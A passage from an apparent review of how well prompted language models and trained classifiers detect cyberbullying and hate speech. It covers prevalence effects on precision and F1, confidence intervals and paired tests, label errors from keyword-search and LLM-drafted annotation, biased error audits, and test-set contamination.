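The 5% row is close to the prevalence in Van Hee and colleagues' ASKfm collection, and researchers have also found bullying to be rare on Twitter. GPT-4.1 has the highest F1 at higher prevalences, but Claude 3 Opus overtakes it below about 7%, because false alarms start to affect F1 more than missed bullying does. A platform where bullying is this rare could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on the published ranking.

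A low false-alarm rate is not enough on its own, because a model can achieve it by flagging very little. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, OLMo-2-7B was the model with a low false-alarm rate, but it let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B both flagged the statement.

Acting only on comments that all three models flag would help more. Muminovic found just 12 harmless comments that all three flagged, so the false-positive rate would be 0.3%. The counts also imply that this rule would catch between 44% and 72% of the harmful comments, depending on how far the models' misses overlap. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be between 0.58 and 0.69, instead of 0.18. However, at least a quarter of the bullying would get through, and every comment would need three requests.

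F1 can also overstate how well a classifier works when harmful posts are common. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of harmful posts, $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. On Muminovic's comments that would be 0.42, well below all three models, but it is much higher when most posts are hateful. *Baszta* (2026) compares two fine-tuned Polish classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detection. The first has an F1 of 0.767 and the second 0.644, but the first also flags 66.1% of the harmless cases, against 33.4% for the second. The published rates imply that about 70% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flags everything would score about 0.83, higher than either classifier.

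### What newer models score

The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when a model is used on milder comment sections, but they probably don't. Harmless comments under a heated video are often sarcastic or angry, so they are easier to mistake for bullying than comments on a recipe.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, without examples, and had them judge different samples of 1,000 posts. Human annotators found 2.7% of the posts unsafe in a random sample and 83.7% in a sample of posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations.

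| Model | Sample | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Random | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Already moderated | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | Random | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Already moderated | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With the same policy text, GPT-5.6 scores 0.92 on one sample and 0.41 on the other. The two models are indistinguishable on the already moderated posts, but one is much better than the other on the random sample.

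The formula can also mislead when its inputs come from a different kind of sample. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about two-thirds of the safe posts in the moderated sample, which are borderline cases almost by definition, but between 1% and 2% of those in the random sample. It flagged none of 1,000 posts by news organizations, universities and similar accounts. Applying the formula at 2.7% prevalence, with the recall and false-positive rate from the moderated sample, would have predicted a precision of 0.04, whereas the measured precision was 0.55.

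The precision of 0.18 for GPT-4.1 is therefore likely to be too pessimistic. But at a prevalence of 1%, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.85% of harmless comments for at least half of its flags to be right. A precision of 0.887 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, some 35 times lower than on YouTube. Recall may also be lower, as both newer models missed far more of the harmful comments in the random sample.

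These results still leave a reasonable case for prompting. Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines software and people, had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts. It flagged no safe posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The prompt also affects how readily a model flags posts. Adding detailed rules to the bare list of labels roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Muminovic's prompt had no rules, so a more detailed one might have reduced the false alarms.

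Precision falls further at even lower prevalence. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. GPT-5.1, prompted zero-shot with a definition of hate speech and a list of its typical forms, achieved high recall only with very low precision. With GPT-4.1's rates from YouTube, the formula gives a precision of 0.06 at 0.29% prevalence.

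The best trained classifiers in that study were not reliable either, though Tonneau and colleagues had not trained them on these tweets. But they return a score for each tweet, which lets moderators read the highest-scoring tweets first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators who read only those would find hate about 16 times as often as they would by reading at random. GPT-5.1 returned only a 1 or 0, so its output could not be used to rank tweets in the same way. Asking it for a score from 0 to 100 could solve this, but a study would need to check whether the scores put the worst posts first.

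A new model can also score poorly on a curated test. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.440 at detecting defamatory offences in German with a minimal zero-shot prompt, and beat only one of the other models. Recognizing a criminal offence is a narrower task than recognizing an insult, and the prompt contained little information about it. None of these newer tests is about cyberbullying alone, so they cannot replace Muminovic's figures, but they make it unwise to assume that a 2026 model would score higher.

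### How much of a score is luck

A different sample of comments from the same videos would have given slightly different scores. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ posts, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, intervals calculated in this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. For recall, $n$ is the number of harmful posts only. GPT-4.1's recall of 0.841, measured on 1,334 harmful comments, has an interval of 0.820 to 0.860. With only 50 harmful comments, a recall of 0.84 would have an interval of 0.71 to 0.92.

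A random sample has a realistic class balance but may contain too few harmful posts to measure recall precisely. The random Bluesky sample had fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the interval for Gemini 3.5's recall runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 1,334 harmful comments by random sampling would mean labelling about 133,000 comments. An approach that requires less labelling is to measure recall on a collection enriched with bullying and the false-positive rate on a random sample, where nearly every post is harmless, then combine them with the formula. This may still overestimate recall if the enriched collection contains mostly blatant cases.

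Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall of 0.875 has an interval of 0.856 to 0.892, which overlaps with GPT-4.1's. Many readers would conclude that the difference could be chance. But both models judged the same comments, and if the sample happened to contain many easy ones, both benefited. A paired test removes this shared luck by looking only at the comments on which the models differ. Let $b$ be the number of harmful comments that only Gemini caught and $c$ the number that only GPT-4.1 caught. McNemar's test calculates

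$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Muminovic doesn't report $b$ and $c$, but the totals are enough here. Gemini caught 45 more harmful comments, so $b-c=45$. The two models missed 212 and 167, so they can differ on at most 379. The result is at least $45^2/379 = 5.3$, and Gemini's higher recall is statistically significant despite the overlap.

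F1 is not a simple proportion, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 5,080 comments at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference between two models, and repeat this thousands of times. A rougher calculation from the counts gives margins of error of about 0.015 for Gemini's F1 and 0.017 for Claude's. The 0.01 gap between them could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's lead of about 0.05 is unlikely to be.

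All of this covers only the chance variation in which comments were drawn from these four videos. Comments under one video share targets, jokes and slang, so 5,080 of them carry less information than 5,080 comments from different videos. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of comments per video and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a video. With 1,270 comments per video and a $\rho$ of just 0.01, the effective sample is about 370 comments. Labelling 127 comments from each of forty videos would have taken the same effort and given an effective sample of about 2,250.

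### Images and videos: 23 items

The same problem is far more serious in *Multimodal Cyberbullying Detection on Social Media Using LLMs* (Catalano, Chezzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of zero-shot prompting on images and short videos. The abstract mentions experiments on over 5,000 items from Telegram, Reddit and X with LLaMA 4, Gemma 3 and Gemini, but the published scores come from 23 items. Raters scored each item for revenge porn, racism, body shaming and "happy slapping" (filming or glorifying a physical assault), giving 92 item-category pairs.

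The main system used Gemma 3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model. Its prompt defined the four categories, and for videos it judged selected frames one by one. Catalano and colleagues chose Gemma because its answers varied less between runs and because several other models often refused to analyse abusive images. They give no separate scores for LLaMA 4 or Gemini, so the study does not show how well either detects cyberbullying.

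The comparison is between the average rating of 24 "AI profiles" and the average rating of 140 people.

| Measure | AI and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.57 | 1.46 |
| Identical ratings | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Catalano and colleagues conclude that the system comes close to the natural level of disagreement between people, but the sample is too small to support this. An agreement of 41.3% on 92 pairs has a confidence interval of 32% to 52%, and the real uncertainty is greater because four ratings of the same picture are not independent.

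The benchmark is also too lenient. The right-hand column compares one person with another, so it includes individual quirks in both people's ratings, most of which averaging over 140 people removes. If ratings scatter independently around a shared average, a typical person would differ from that average by about $1.46/\sqrt{2} = 1.03$. The system's error would then be about 50% larger than a single person's, even though its ratings are also averages.

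The AI ratings were on average 1.48 points lower than the human ones, which accounts for almost all of the error of 1.57. The paper describes them as slightly lower, but how serious the gap is depends on the human rating scale, which the paper gives as 0 to 5 in some places and 0 to 10 in others. If the scale is 0 to 5, the system underrates harm by almost a third of the range. The correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings is more encouraging, as it suggests that the system can tell worse items from milder ones. A simple correction might then fix much of the bias, though it would need labelled examples.

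The paper also states that the approach outperforms conventional classifiers, but it reports no results for any conventional classifier. It also omits precision, recall and F1, so its results cannot be compared with Muminovic's. Catalano and colleagues report that people have already labelled 627 of the collected items. Running all the candidate models on those items, with a trained image classifier for comparison, would be a much better test.

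## Errors and conventions in the labels

Accuracy, F1 and kappa all treat the gold label as the right answer. If an annotator marked a harmless joke as bullying, a model that labels it harmless is marked wrong. Occasional mistakes like this lower all models' scores about equally. Labels that follow a doubtful rule distort comparisons more, because a trained classifier learns the rule from thousands of examples, while a zero-shot model has never seen it. Other posts have no single right label, and sensible readers disagree about them.

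### A search that also assigned the labels

The Kaggle cyberbullying tweets come from Wang, Fu and Lu (2020), in *SOSNet*. They wanted a classifier that could tell whether a bully was attacking the victim's age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. They combined six older Twitter collections and sorted the bullying tweets into these classes by hand. This gave them 6,489 tweets about gender but only 165 about age, too few to train on. To fill the small classes they used Dynamic Query Expansion, which starts from a few search words and keeps replacing them with better ones:

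1. A researcher picks a seed query that roughly captures the class, such as "middle school" for age, and a program selects the existing tweets that match it.
2. The program ranks the words in those tweets by TF-IDF, a weight that is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection as a whole. It keeps the top 30.
3. It joins the top three words into one search and downloads up to 5,000 more tweets. If those three words work badly, the researchers try other combinations from the top five.
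4. The 30 words become the new seed query, and the process starts again.

The loop ends when the word list stops changing much. If $C_t$ is the list in round $t$ and $w_t$ gives the weight of each word, the program calculates

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C_t \setminus C_{t+1}} w_t(i) + \sum_{j \in C_{t+1} \setminus C_t} w_{t+1}(j)}{\sum_{k \in C_t} w_t(k) + \sum_{l \in C_{t+1}} w_{t+1}(l)}$$

This is the share of the total weight that belongs to words found in only one of the two lists. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

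A downloaded tweet joins the age class because it contains words typical of that class, and nobody in this loop decides whether it bullies anyone. Wang and colleagues report that the result had few outliers, if any, "upon a brief visual check". The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Class | Tweets before the search | Tweets after the search | Share from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
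| Age | 165 | 10,010 | 98% |
| Ethnicity | 272 | 12,730 | 98% |
| Gender | 6,489 | 10,277 | 37% |
| Religion | 1,933 | 9,367 | 79% |
| Other | 7,717 | 8,084 | 5% |

They then drew 8,000 tweets at random from each class, so about 63% of the bullying tweets in the public set should come from the search. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj describe the set as manually annotated, but little more than a third of its bullying tweets were annotated that way.

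A classifier can use the search words alone to recognize a class gathered in this way. Wang and colleagues tested 48 combinations of text representation and classifier on the five bullying classes. A decision-tree method that used only how often each word occurred had the highest accuracy, 94.4%. The best system with a BERT-type representation reached 92.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that vocabulary separates the classes, and that the search contributed by making the vocabulary less varied.

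Wang and colleagues' error analysis supports this suspicion, although they take it as a sign that the search was robust. In a smaller test on 1,000 tweets, their model made 73 errors, only 14 of them on tweets from the search. If the test had the same mix as the full set, the model was wrong on about 2% of the tweets from the search and 16% of the hand-labelled ones. Part of this gap arises because the model often confused "gender" with "other", and most tweets in those two classes are hand-labelled. Even so, if the search words reveal the class, one would expect a large batch of unusually easy tweets.

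Keyword searches are common in this field. Salawu, Lumsden and He (2021) gathered 62,587 tweets with query terms chosen to find insults, threats and other abuse. As *Abusive language detection in youtube comments leveraging replies as conversational context* points out, a collection made this way misses abuse that doesn't use the chosen words. For the Kaggle tweets, the search also supplied the label. This favours trained classifiers, which can learn from the training tweets that those containing "school" are usually labelled "age". A zero-shot model has to infer what the class contains from the word "age", so the two kinds of model are likely to differ most on that class.

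### Mentioning bullying and doing it

Wang and colleagues give "shoutout to all the girls who bullied me in middle and high school" as an example of the age class. The writer is a former victim, and the tweet doesn't attack anyone for being young or old, but a search for words about bullying and school would find it. One of their examples for ethnicity, "plz stop demonizing black womens sexuality k thx", objects to an insult rather than making one.

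An LLM prompted to decide whether the first tweet is cyberbullying should output "no", which would be scored as an error. A BERT-family model trained on the same collection will probably predict "age" and be scored as correct. This mattered less in the original task, because Wang and colleagues assumed that an earlier filter had already selected the bullying tweets, so "age" could be read as a topic label. Many later studies merge the five classes into one, as Ogunleye and Dharmaraj did for one of their datasets, and the former victim's tweet then counts as bullying.

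Labelling posts by topic is reasonable if the aim is to find posts about cyberbullying. *Social media users' attitudes toward cyberbullying during the COVID-19 pandemic* labelled 1,500 posts from the Chinese network Weibo as related to cyberbullying or not. One of the related posts came from a person who had argued with trolls and found the abuse terrifying. Three coders agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.72. High agreement shows only that annotators applied the same rule, not that a dataset records who is bullying whom.

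Retaliating is harder to classify than mentioning, because a victim who answers an insult with an insult is being aggressive. *A Labeled Dataset for Investigating Cyberbullying Content Patterns in Instagram* (Hamlett, Powell and colleagues, 2022) counts such replies as cyberbullying but records their purpose. Of its 1,065 bullying comments, 78 were in self-defence and 88 in defence of someone else. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) treats the "aggressive victim" as a separate role from the bully. Under Olweus's criteria, many of these replies would not be bullying, since the writer has less power than the attacker and did not start the exchange. A researcher can specify the convention in one sentence of the prompt, but only if they know which one the annotators followed.

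### One label for many posts

Some of the hand-labelled Kaggle tweets come from a collection that Chatzakou and colleagues (2017) built for *Mean Birds* to find abusive users rather than abusive tweets. Five crowdworkers labelled each batch of a user's tweets as normal, aggressive, bullying or spam, and the majority decided. To be labelled a bully, a user had to have repeatedly posted hostile tweets, at least two, on the same topic. This criterion follows the definition of bullying more closely than most datasets do, but no single tweet can meet it.

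*A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) nevertheless split the 1,303 batches into 9,484 tweets and gave each tweet the label of its batch. Harmless tweets in a bullying batch were therefore labelled as bullying. Hamlett and colleagues labelled every comment in 50 Instagram threads that earlier annotators had marked as cyberbullying, and only 1,045 of the 3,705 comments (28%) were bullying. Copying the thread's label to each comment would have made 72% of the labels wrong. A batch of tweets by one user probably contains a higher share of abuse than a thread with many writers, but the share of wrong labels on Twitter could still be large.

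Another source, the Waseem collection, supplied 5,475 of the 7,717 tweets that Wang and colleagues first placed under "other". *Analysing Cyberbullying using Natural Language Processing by Understanding Jargon in Social Media* (2021) found labeling errors in both directions in this collection. Wang and colleagues believe that annotator error explains many of their model's mistakes. They cite a tweet about a religious rule under which two women's testimony can replace one man's. The tweet is labeled "religion", but the model chose "gender", which they consider correct. Both labels are defensible because the tweet criticizes a religion for how it treats women, so the error is arguably the rule that each tweet can belong to only one class.

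### Formspring, labelled twice

The other widely used collection comes from Formspring. According to *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020), its creators picked 50 of the site's users at random and had three crowdworkers with no training in the task judge each question and answer. A post counted as bullying if two of them said yes.

In *Cyberbullying Detection – Technical Report 2/2018*, Ptaszyński, Leliwa and colleagues relabelled all 12,772 posts. They tested 16 candidates on 30 posts and chose eight as annotators, mostly psychology graduate students. The two best candidates matched the prepared answers on only 24 posts. Three annotators then judged each post, with "uncertain" as an allowed answer, and agreed on 88.6% of the posts. Three others judged the remaining 1,452 and did not agree on 699, so an expert made the final decision on the hardest cases.

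Agreement between annotators averaged 90.86% in the first round. The report gives no kappa, partly on the grounds that only the target can really say whether a post is bullying. Because nearly nine posts in ten are obviously harmless, the annotators would have agreed on roughly 80% of posts by chance, so 90.86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. On the 1,452 difficult posts, average agreement ranged from 59% to 76%, depending on the annotator.

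| | New label: harmful | New label: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old label: bullying | 521 | 281 |
| Old label: not bullying | 392 | 11,578 |

The two sets of labels agree on 94.7% of the posts but disagree on many of the harmful ones. Of the posts labelled as bullying under the old labels, 35% are harmless under the new ones, and 43% of the posts labelled as harmful under the new labels were harmless under the old ones. A model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would therefore score an F1 of 0.61 on the old ones.

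Some of the 673 label changes must come from a stricter rule rather than from correcting errors. The new guidelines required annotators to ignore bad language unless it was aimed at a person or at something important to that person. Before the relabeling began, Ptaszyński, Leliwa and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20% of the old bullying labels were wrong, about half the share that the new annotators removed.

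The report evaluates seven systems against both sets of labels. Samurai and the five anonymous systems are commercial products. FastText is a simple text classifier. The researchers trained it on the Formspring posts, using the old labels for the first column and the new labels for the second.

| System | F1, old labels | F1, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Samurai | 0.630 | 0.823 |
| fastText | 0.444 | 0.486 |
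| System B | 0.194 | 0.390 |
| System A | 0.182 | 0.360 |
| System E | 0.179 | 0.294 |
| System C | 0.156 | 0.292 |
| System D | 0.125 | 0.195 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but fastText's lead over System B falls from 25 points on the old labels to under 10 on the new ones. The five anonymous commercial systems had not been trained on these posts, and relabelling raised their scores by 56% to 101%, compared with 9% for fastText. One explanation is that fastText had learned some of the old annotators' habits and got credit for repeating them. A zero-shot LLM has not been trained on these posts either, so a test on the old labels may well understate its performance too.

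Samurai's score is less informative because its maker paid for the new labels and spent three working days adjusting the system to the wishes of a role-played client who could consult the relabelled posts. The researchers also tuned the other systems' settings for the best F1, but without access to anyone's wishes about individual kinds of post.

### When readers disagree

More careful annotation cannot remove every disagreement, because people can rate the same comment differently without either being mistaken. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, with other factors held constant. If 30% of other participants found a comment toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would. People who often saw others being targeted were less likely than average to call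 a comment toxic, perhaps because they were used to it.

Annotators' disagreements are usually settled by a vote, so the share of items labeled as cyberbullying depends on how many votes are required. In *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015), five people judged each thread in a set limited to threads with at least 40% negative comments. About 76% of the threads received at least one vote for cyberbullying, but only a little over half received a majority. Majority voting also discards information about how much the annotators agreed, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote produce the same label.

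Another approach is to remove the doubtful posts. In *Curating Cyberbullying Datasets*, Gomez, Sztainberg and Trana (2021) started with about 19,000 YouTube comments that crowdworkers had labelled. They trained several algorithms on the comments and kept a comment only if every algorithm gave it the same label as the majority of the workers. A neural network performed much better on the filtered datasets than on the original one.

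This improvement has two possible causes. Filtering removes wrong labels, which helps the network learn. It also removes hard comments, which makes the test easier. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 850 clear comments and 60% of 150 ambiguous ones. Its overall accuracy is 89.75%. Dropping the ambiguous comments raises that to 95%, although the classifier has not changed. Training on filtered comments and testing on unfiltered ones would separate the two effects.

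Filtering could also bias a comparison between models. The filter keeps comments that its algorithms could classify easily, and a classifier that works in a similar way will probably classify them easily too. A prompted LLM might have its greatest advantage on the sarcastic or coded comments that the filter removed.

A less wasteful method is to publish every annotator's answer. In *CyberAgressionAdo-Large*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues did this for French group chats about online hate and studied where the annotators differed. Researchers can then report a model's score separately for posts on which all annotators agreed and posts on which they split. A model that makes errors only on split posts is much better than one that makes as many errors on clear cases.

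### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

The effect of purely random mistakes is easy to calculate when there are two classes. Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that mistakes are equally likely on every post. The model scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

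Random mistakes in the test labels narrow the measured gap between two models but do not reverse their order, apart from chance variation in a small test. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 82% of the time scores 75.6%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 10.4.

By the same formula, a perfect model would score only $1-e$, which is 90% in this case. If a model scores well above that, either the labels are more accurate than the researcher thought or the model has learned to repeat the labelling errors. This is another reason to doubt the 0.99 that Saeid and colleagues reported on the Kaggle tweets, because if even 2% of the labels in that set are random mistakes, no model should reach 0.99 by classifying the tweets correctly.

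The result is quite different if the labeling errors follow a pattern that a trained model can learn. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 have the wrong label because of a doubtful rule. A prompted LLM that was not given the rule predicts the true label for 95% of the posts in both groups. A trained model predicts the true label for 90% of the 900 correctly labeled posts, but it has learned to reproduce the wrong label on 90 of the other 100.

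| | Prompted LLM | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 900 clean posts | 855 | 810 |
| Points on the 100 mislabelled posts | 5 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy | 86% | 90% |
| Posts on which the model is truly right | 855 + 95 = 950 | 810 + 10 = 820 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 82% |

The trained model wins the test by four points and is really worse by 13. In general, if a model repeats a share $q$ of the wrong labels, then

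$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = e(2q-1)$$

Wrong labels raise a model's measured score if the model repeats more than half of them, and lower the score if it repeats fewer than half. The trained model repeats 90% of them ($q = 0.9$) and gains eight points, while the prompted LLM repeats 5% ($q = 0.05$) and loses nine.

Under the same formula, label errors can favour the prompted LLM instead of the trained model. Suppose a language model drafted the labels for 1,000 posts and human annotators missed 60 of its mistakes. A prompted LLM with similar error patterns repeats 54 of those mistakes and is right on 90% of the 940 correctly labelled posts, so it scores 90.0% although its true accuracy is 85.2%. A classifier trained on other data, with a true accuracy of 90% on both groups of posts, would score only 85.2%.

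### Labels drafted by a language model

*Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (Zhu, Zou and Wu, 2025) describes CHNCI, a cyberbullying dataset of 415,463 comments on 195 public incidents from Chinese social media. A Chinese version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters first proposed labels for each comment using three methods. In the first, it explained the comment with the help of five examples. In the second, it reasoned through the comment step by step. In the third, it answered five differently worded prompts several times each, and a vote decided the result. A program then combined the three labels. Because they all came from the same model, they probably share some mistakes that combining them cannot remove.

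Human annotators saw each comment together with the generated explanation and chose "cyberbullying" or "non-cyberbullying". In a trial with one person, the explanations raised the speed from about 120 comments an hour to 360. At these rates, each annotator would need roughly 1,150 hours for the full collection instead of 3,460. Explanations can also make labels more accurate, for example by pointing out a historical reference that the annotator had missed.

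An annotator who has ten seconds per comment may accept a plausible explanation on the screen even if it is wrong. Agreement between the three annotators does not rule this out, because they saw the same explanations and could all have followed the same bad one. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.609, with one pair as low as 0.436. In a separate check of 300 comments, another reader agreed with 281 of the labels, or 93.7%. Given the sample size, the true share of doubtful labels could be from 4% to 10%, or higher if this reader also saw the explanations.

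Zhu and colleagues then used CHNCI to compare prompted LLMs with fine-tuned models. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Labelled comments used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 600 | 63.00 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,600 | 70.10 |
| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 73.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3, zero-shot | 0 | 73.43 |
| Qwen-7B, zero-shot | 0 | 75.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 5-shot | 5 examples | 81.50 |

Qwen-7B beat BERT by almost 13 points without any labelled comments. The LLM-drafted labels may have favoured it, because language models trained on similar text tend to misclassify similar comments. If Llama misclassified a piece of slang as an insult and the annotators accepted its explanation, Qwen could make the same mistake and be marked correct. BERT could learn the mistake too, but 600 comments would contain few examples of it.

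But this advantage is limited. By the formula above, if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the gap between two models can be distorted by at most $2e$. If 6.3% of the labels are wrong, the maximum is 12.7 points, which would require Qwen to repeat every wrong label and BERT to repeat none. A distortion of a few points is much more plausible. There is also no sign that Llama benefited from having drafted the labels. It scored lower than Qwen zero-shot, and was only about one point ahead when both used several prompts and votes. Most of BERT's deficit probably comes from having so little training data.

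The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because the proportion of bullying comments in the test is unknown. Only 19.2% of the comments in CHNCI are bullying, so a program that always answers "non-cyberbullying" would be right on 80.8% of them. If the test had the same mix, this program would beat every model in the table except DeepSeek-V3 with five examples. With that mix and Qwen's accuracy of 75.86%, the F1 of the bullying class could not exceed about 61%. Qwen's reported F1 is 77.74%, which suggests either that the test was more balanced or that the F1 is an average over both classes. The paper does not say which.

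Zhu and colleagues recognized that generated explanations might introduce bias, and compared detection methods with and without them. The methods that generated explanations scored higher. But they would also score higher if the explanations had influenced the labels, because the score measures agreement with those labels. A better check would be to have new annotators label several hundred comments without seeing any machine output, then score BERT and Qwen again on those labels. If Qwen's lead stayed the same, LLM assistance with the original labels would not explain it.

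Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping human and machine labels separate. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo each annotate a collection of harmful YouTube videos. Researchers can then score models, including GPT-4-Turbo, against the experts' labels alone.

### Looking for label errors with a model

A language model can also help find mistakes in existing labels. Researchers run it on the dataset and ask people to recheck the posts where its answer differs from the label. This takes much less work than rechecking every post, but it misses any post on which the model and the annotator made the same mistake.

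In the example with 100 wrong labels, the prompted LLM's prediction differs from the label on 140 posts, 95 of which are mislabelled. Reviewers would find nearly all the errors by rereading these posts, which make up 14% of the data. The trained model's prediction differs from the label on 100 posts, but only 10 of these are mislabelled, because the model has learned to reproduce the other 90 wrong labels. A model that has not been trained on the dataset is therefore much better suited to finding labelling errors. This is also an argument against using Llama 3 to find them in CHNCI.

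Two audits of classifiers' errors show how much the share blamed on the labels can depend on the reviewer. *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability* (2020) examined 299 tweets that its classifier had got wrong and blamed the original label for about 3% of them. An employee of Samurai Labs reviewed the 188 Formspring posts counted as Samurai's false positives and judged the new annotators to be at fault in 79 cases (42%) and another 65 cases to be borderline. The employee also blamed the annotators for 25 of the 143 posts counted as harmful ones that Samurai had missed.

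Accepting all of these verdicts would raise Samurai's F1 from 0.82 to 0.88. Some are convincing, such as those on the 16 posts that closely resembled others labelled "harmful". But the reviewer had helped to build the system and knew which answers were the system's. The audit also covered only posts counted as Samurai's errors. Wrong labels that matched Samurai's answers stayed in place, so corrections could only raise its score. The same bias would arise if a researcher used GPT-5.6 to find label errors, corrected them and then reported that GPT-5.6 had beaten BERT.

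A fairer procedure is to have reviewers check every post on which any model in the comparison disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of posts on which all the models agree with it, without seeing the original label or the models' answers. The random sample provides an estimate of the label errors that model disagreements miss. Reviewers also need a third option for borderline posts. In the Samurai audit, 33 of the 65 borderline posts contained insults that looked consensual, like those between friends, and rereading the text cannot establish whether the people were friends.

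## Test posts that the model has seen before

If a test post and its gold label were in a language model's training data, the model can match the label without classifying the post, a problem called contamination. This mainly favours prompted LLMs, because their developers train them on text from all over the web. Fine-tuned BERT-family models can benefit from a different leak, in which the labelled training posts include near-copies of test posts. Researchers have counted such copies in several datasets of abusive tweets, but nobody seems to have measured contamination in a cyberbullying dataset.

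### How a test set gets into training data

Many cyberbullying datasets are on public websites that a crawler could reach. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj took one of their datasets from GitHub and link to a Google Drive folder for the Kaggle tweets. The Kaggle file lists each tweet next to its class, so anyone who copies the file into their own project also copies the answers.

The original files of some Twitter collections, including the Waseem collection, contain only tweet IDs and labels, because Twitter restricted the sharing of tweets. Training on such a file does not show a model which text belongs to which label, even if the tweets themselves are elsewhere in its training data. This protection fails once someone republishes the tweets with labels. The Kaggle file, for example, contains the full text of thousands of Waseem tweets, each with a label.

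Researchers can also leak test data to a model by using it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by October 2023. In 90 of them, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. These researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the labels. The samples include parts of WikiDetox and the Implicit Hate Corpus, two collections close to cyberbullying. It is not known whether OpenAI trained on any of this data. Its policy excludes data sent through the programming interface (API) from training, so testing through the API is safer.

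Old test sets have had more time to enter the training data of newer models. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on 91 datasets. The contaminated test sets reported for GPT-3, released in 2020, date mostly from 2016, and those for GPT-4, released in 2023, date mostly from 2018 to 2022. The Kaggle tweets came out in 2020, so the training data of an LLM trained in 2026 could include copies made over six years. BERT and RoBERTa are older than the Kaggle file, so their pretraining data cannot include it.

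### Text, labels and descriptions

Most public tweets and comments could be in a model's training data without the annotators' labels. The wording may then be familiar, and replies on the same page may show that someone was hurt, but any advantage is probably small.

Seeing posts together with their labels is much more serious than seeing the text alone. The model may remember the labels of particular posts, and it may also learn the labelling convention. A model that has seen thousands of rows in which tweets about school bullying are labelled "age" has had some of the same training as a fine-tuned BERT, even if it cannot reproduce a single row, so it is misleading to call its test "zero-shot".

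A model's training data may also include a description of the dataset, such as a paper that defines the classes and quotes a few examples. This could help the model tell "other cyberbullying" from "not cyberbullying". It is a milder problem, because a researcher could legitimately put the same description in the prompt. But it gives the model an advantage on a well-known dataset that it would not have on a platform's own posts.

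### How much a remembered label adds

Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share $c$ of the test posts and would otherwise be right with probability $a$ on every post. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = c + (1-c)a$$

If a model perfectly recalls the labels of 20% of the test posts and its true accuracy is 78%, it scores $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.78 = 0.824$, or 82.4%. This is 4.4 points above its true accuracy, enough to reverse many published comparisons.

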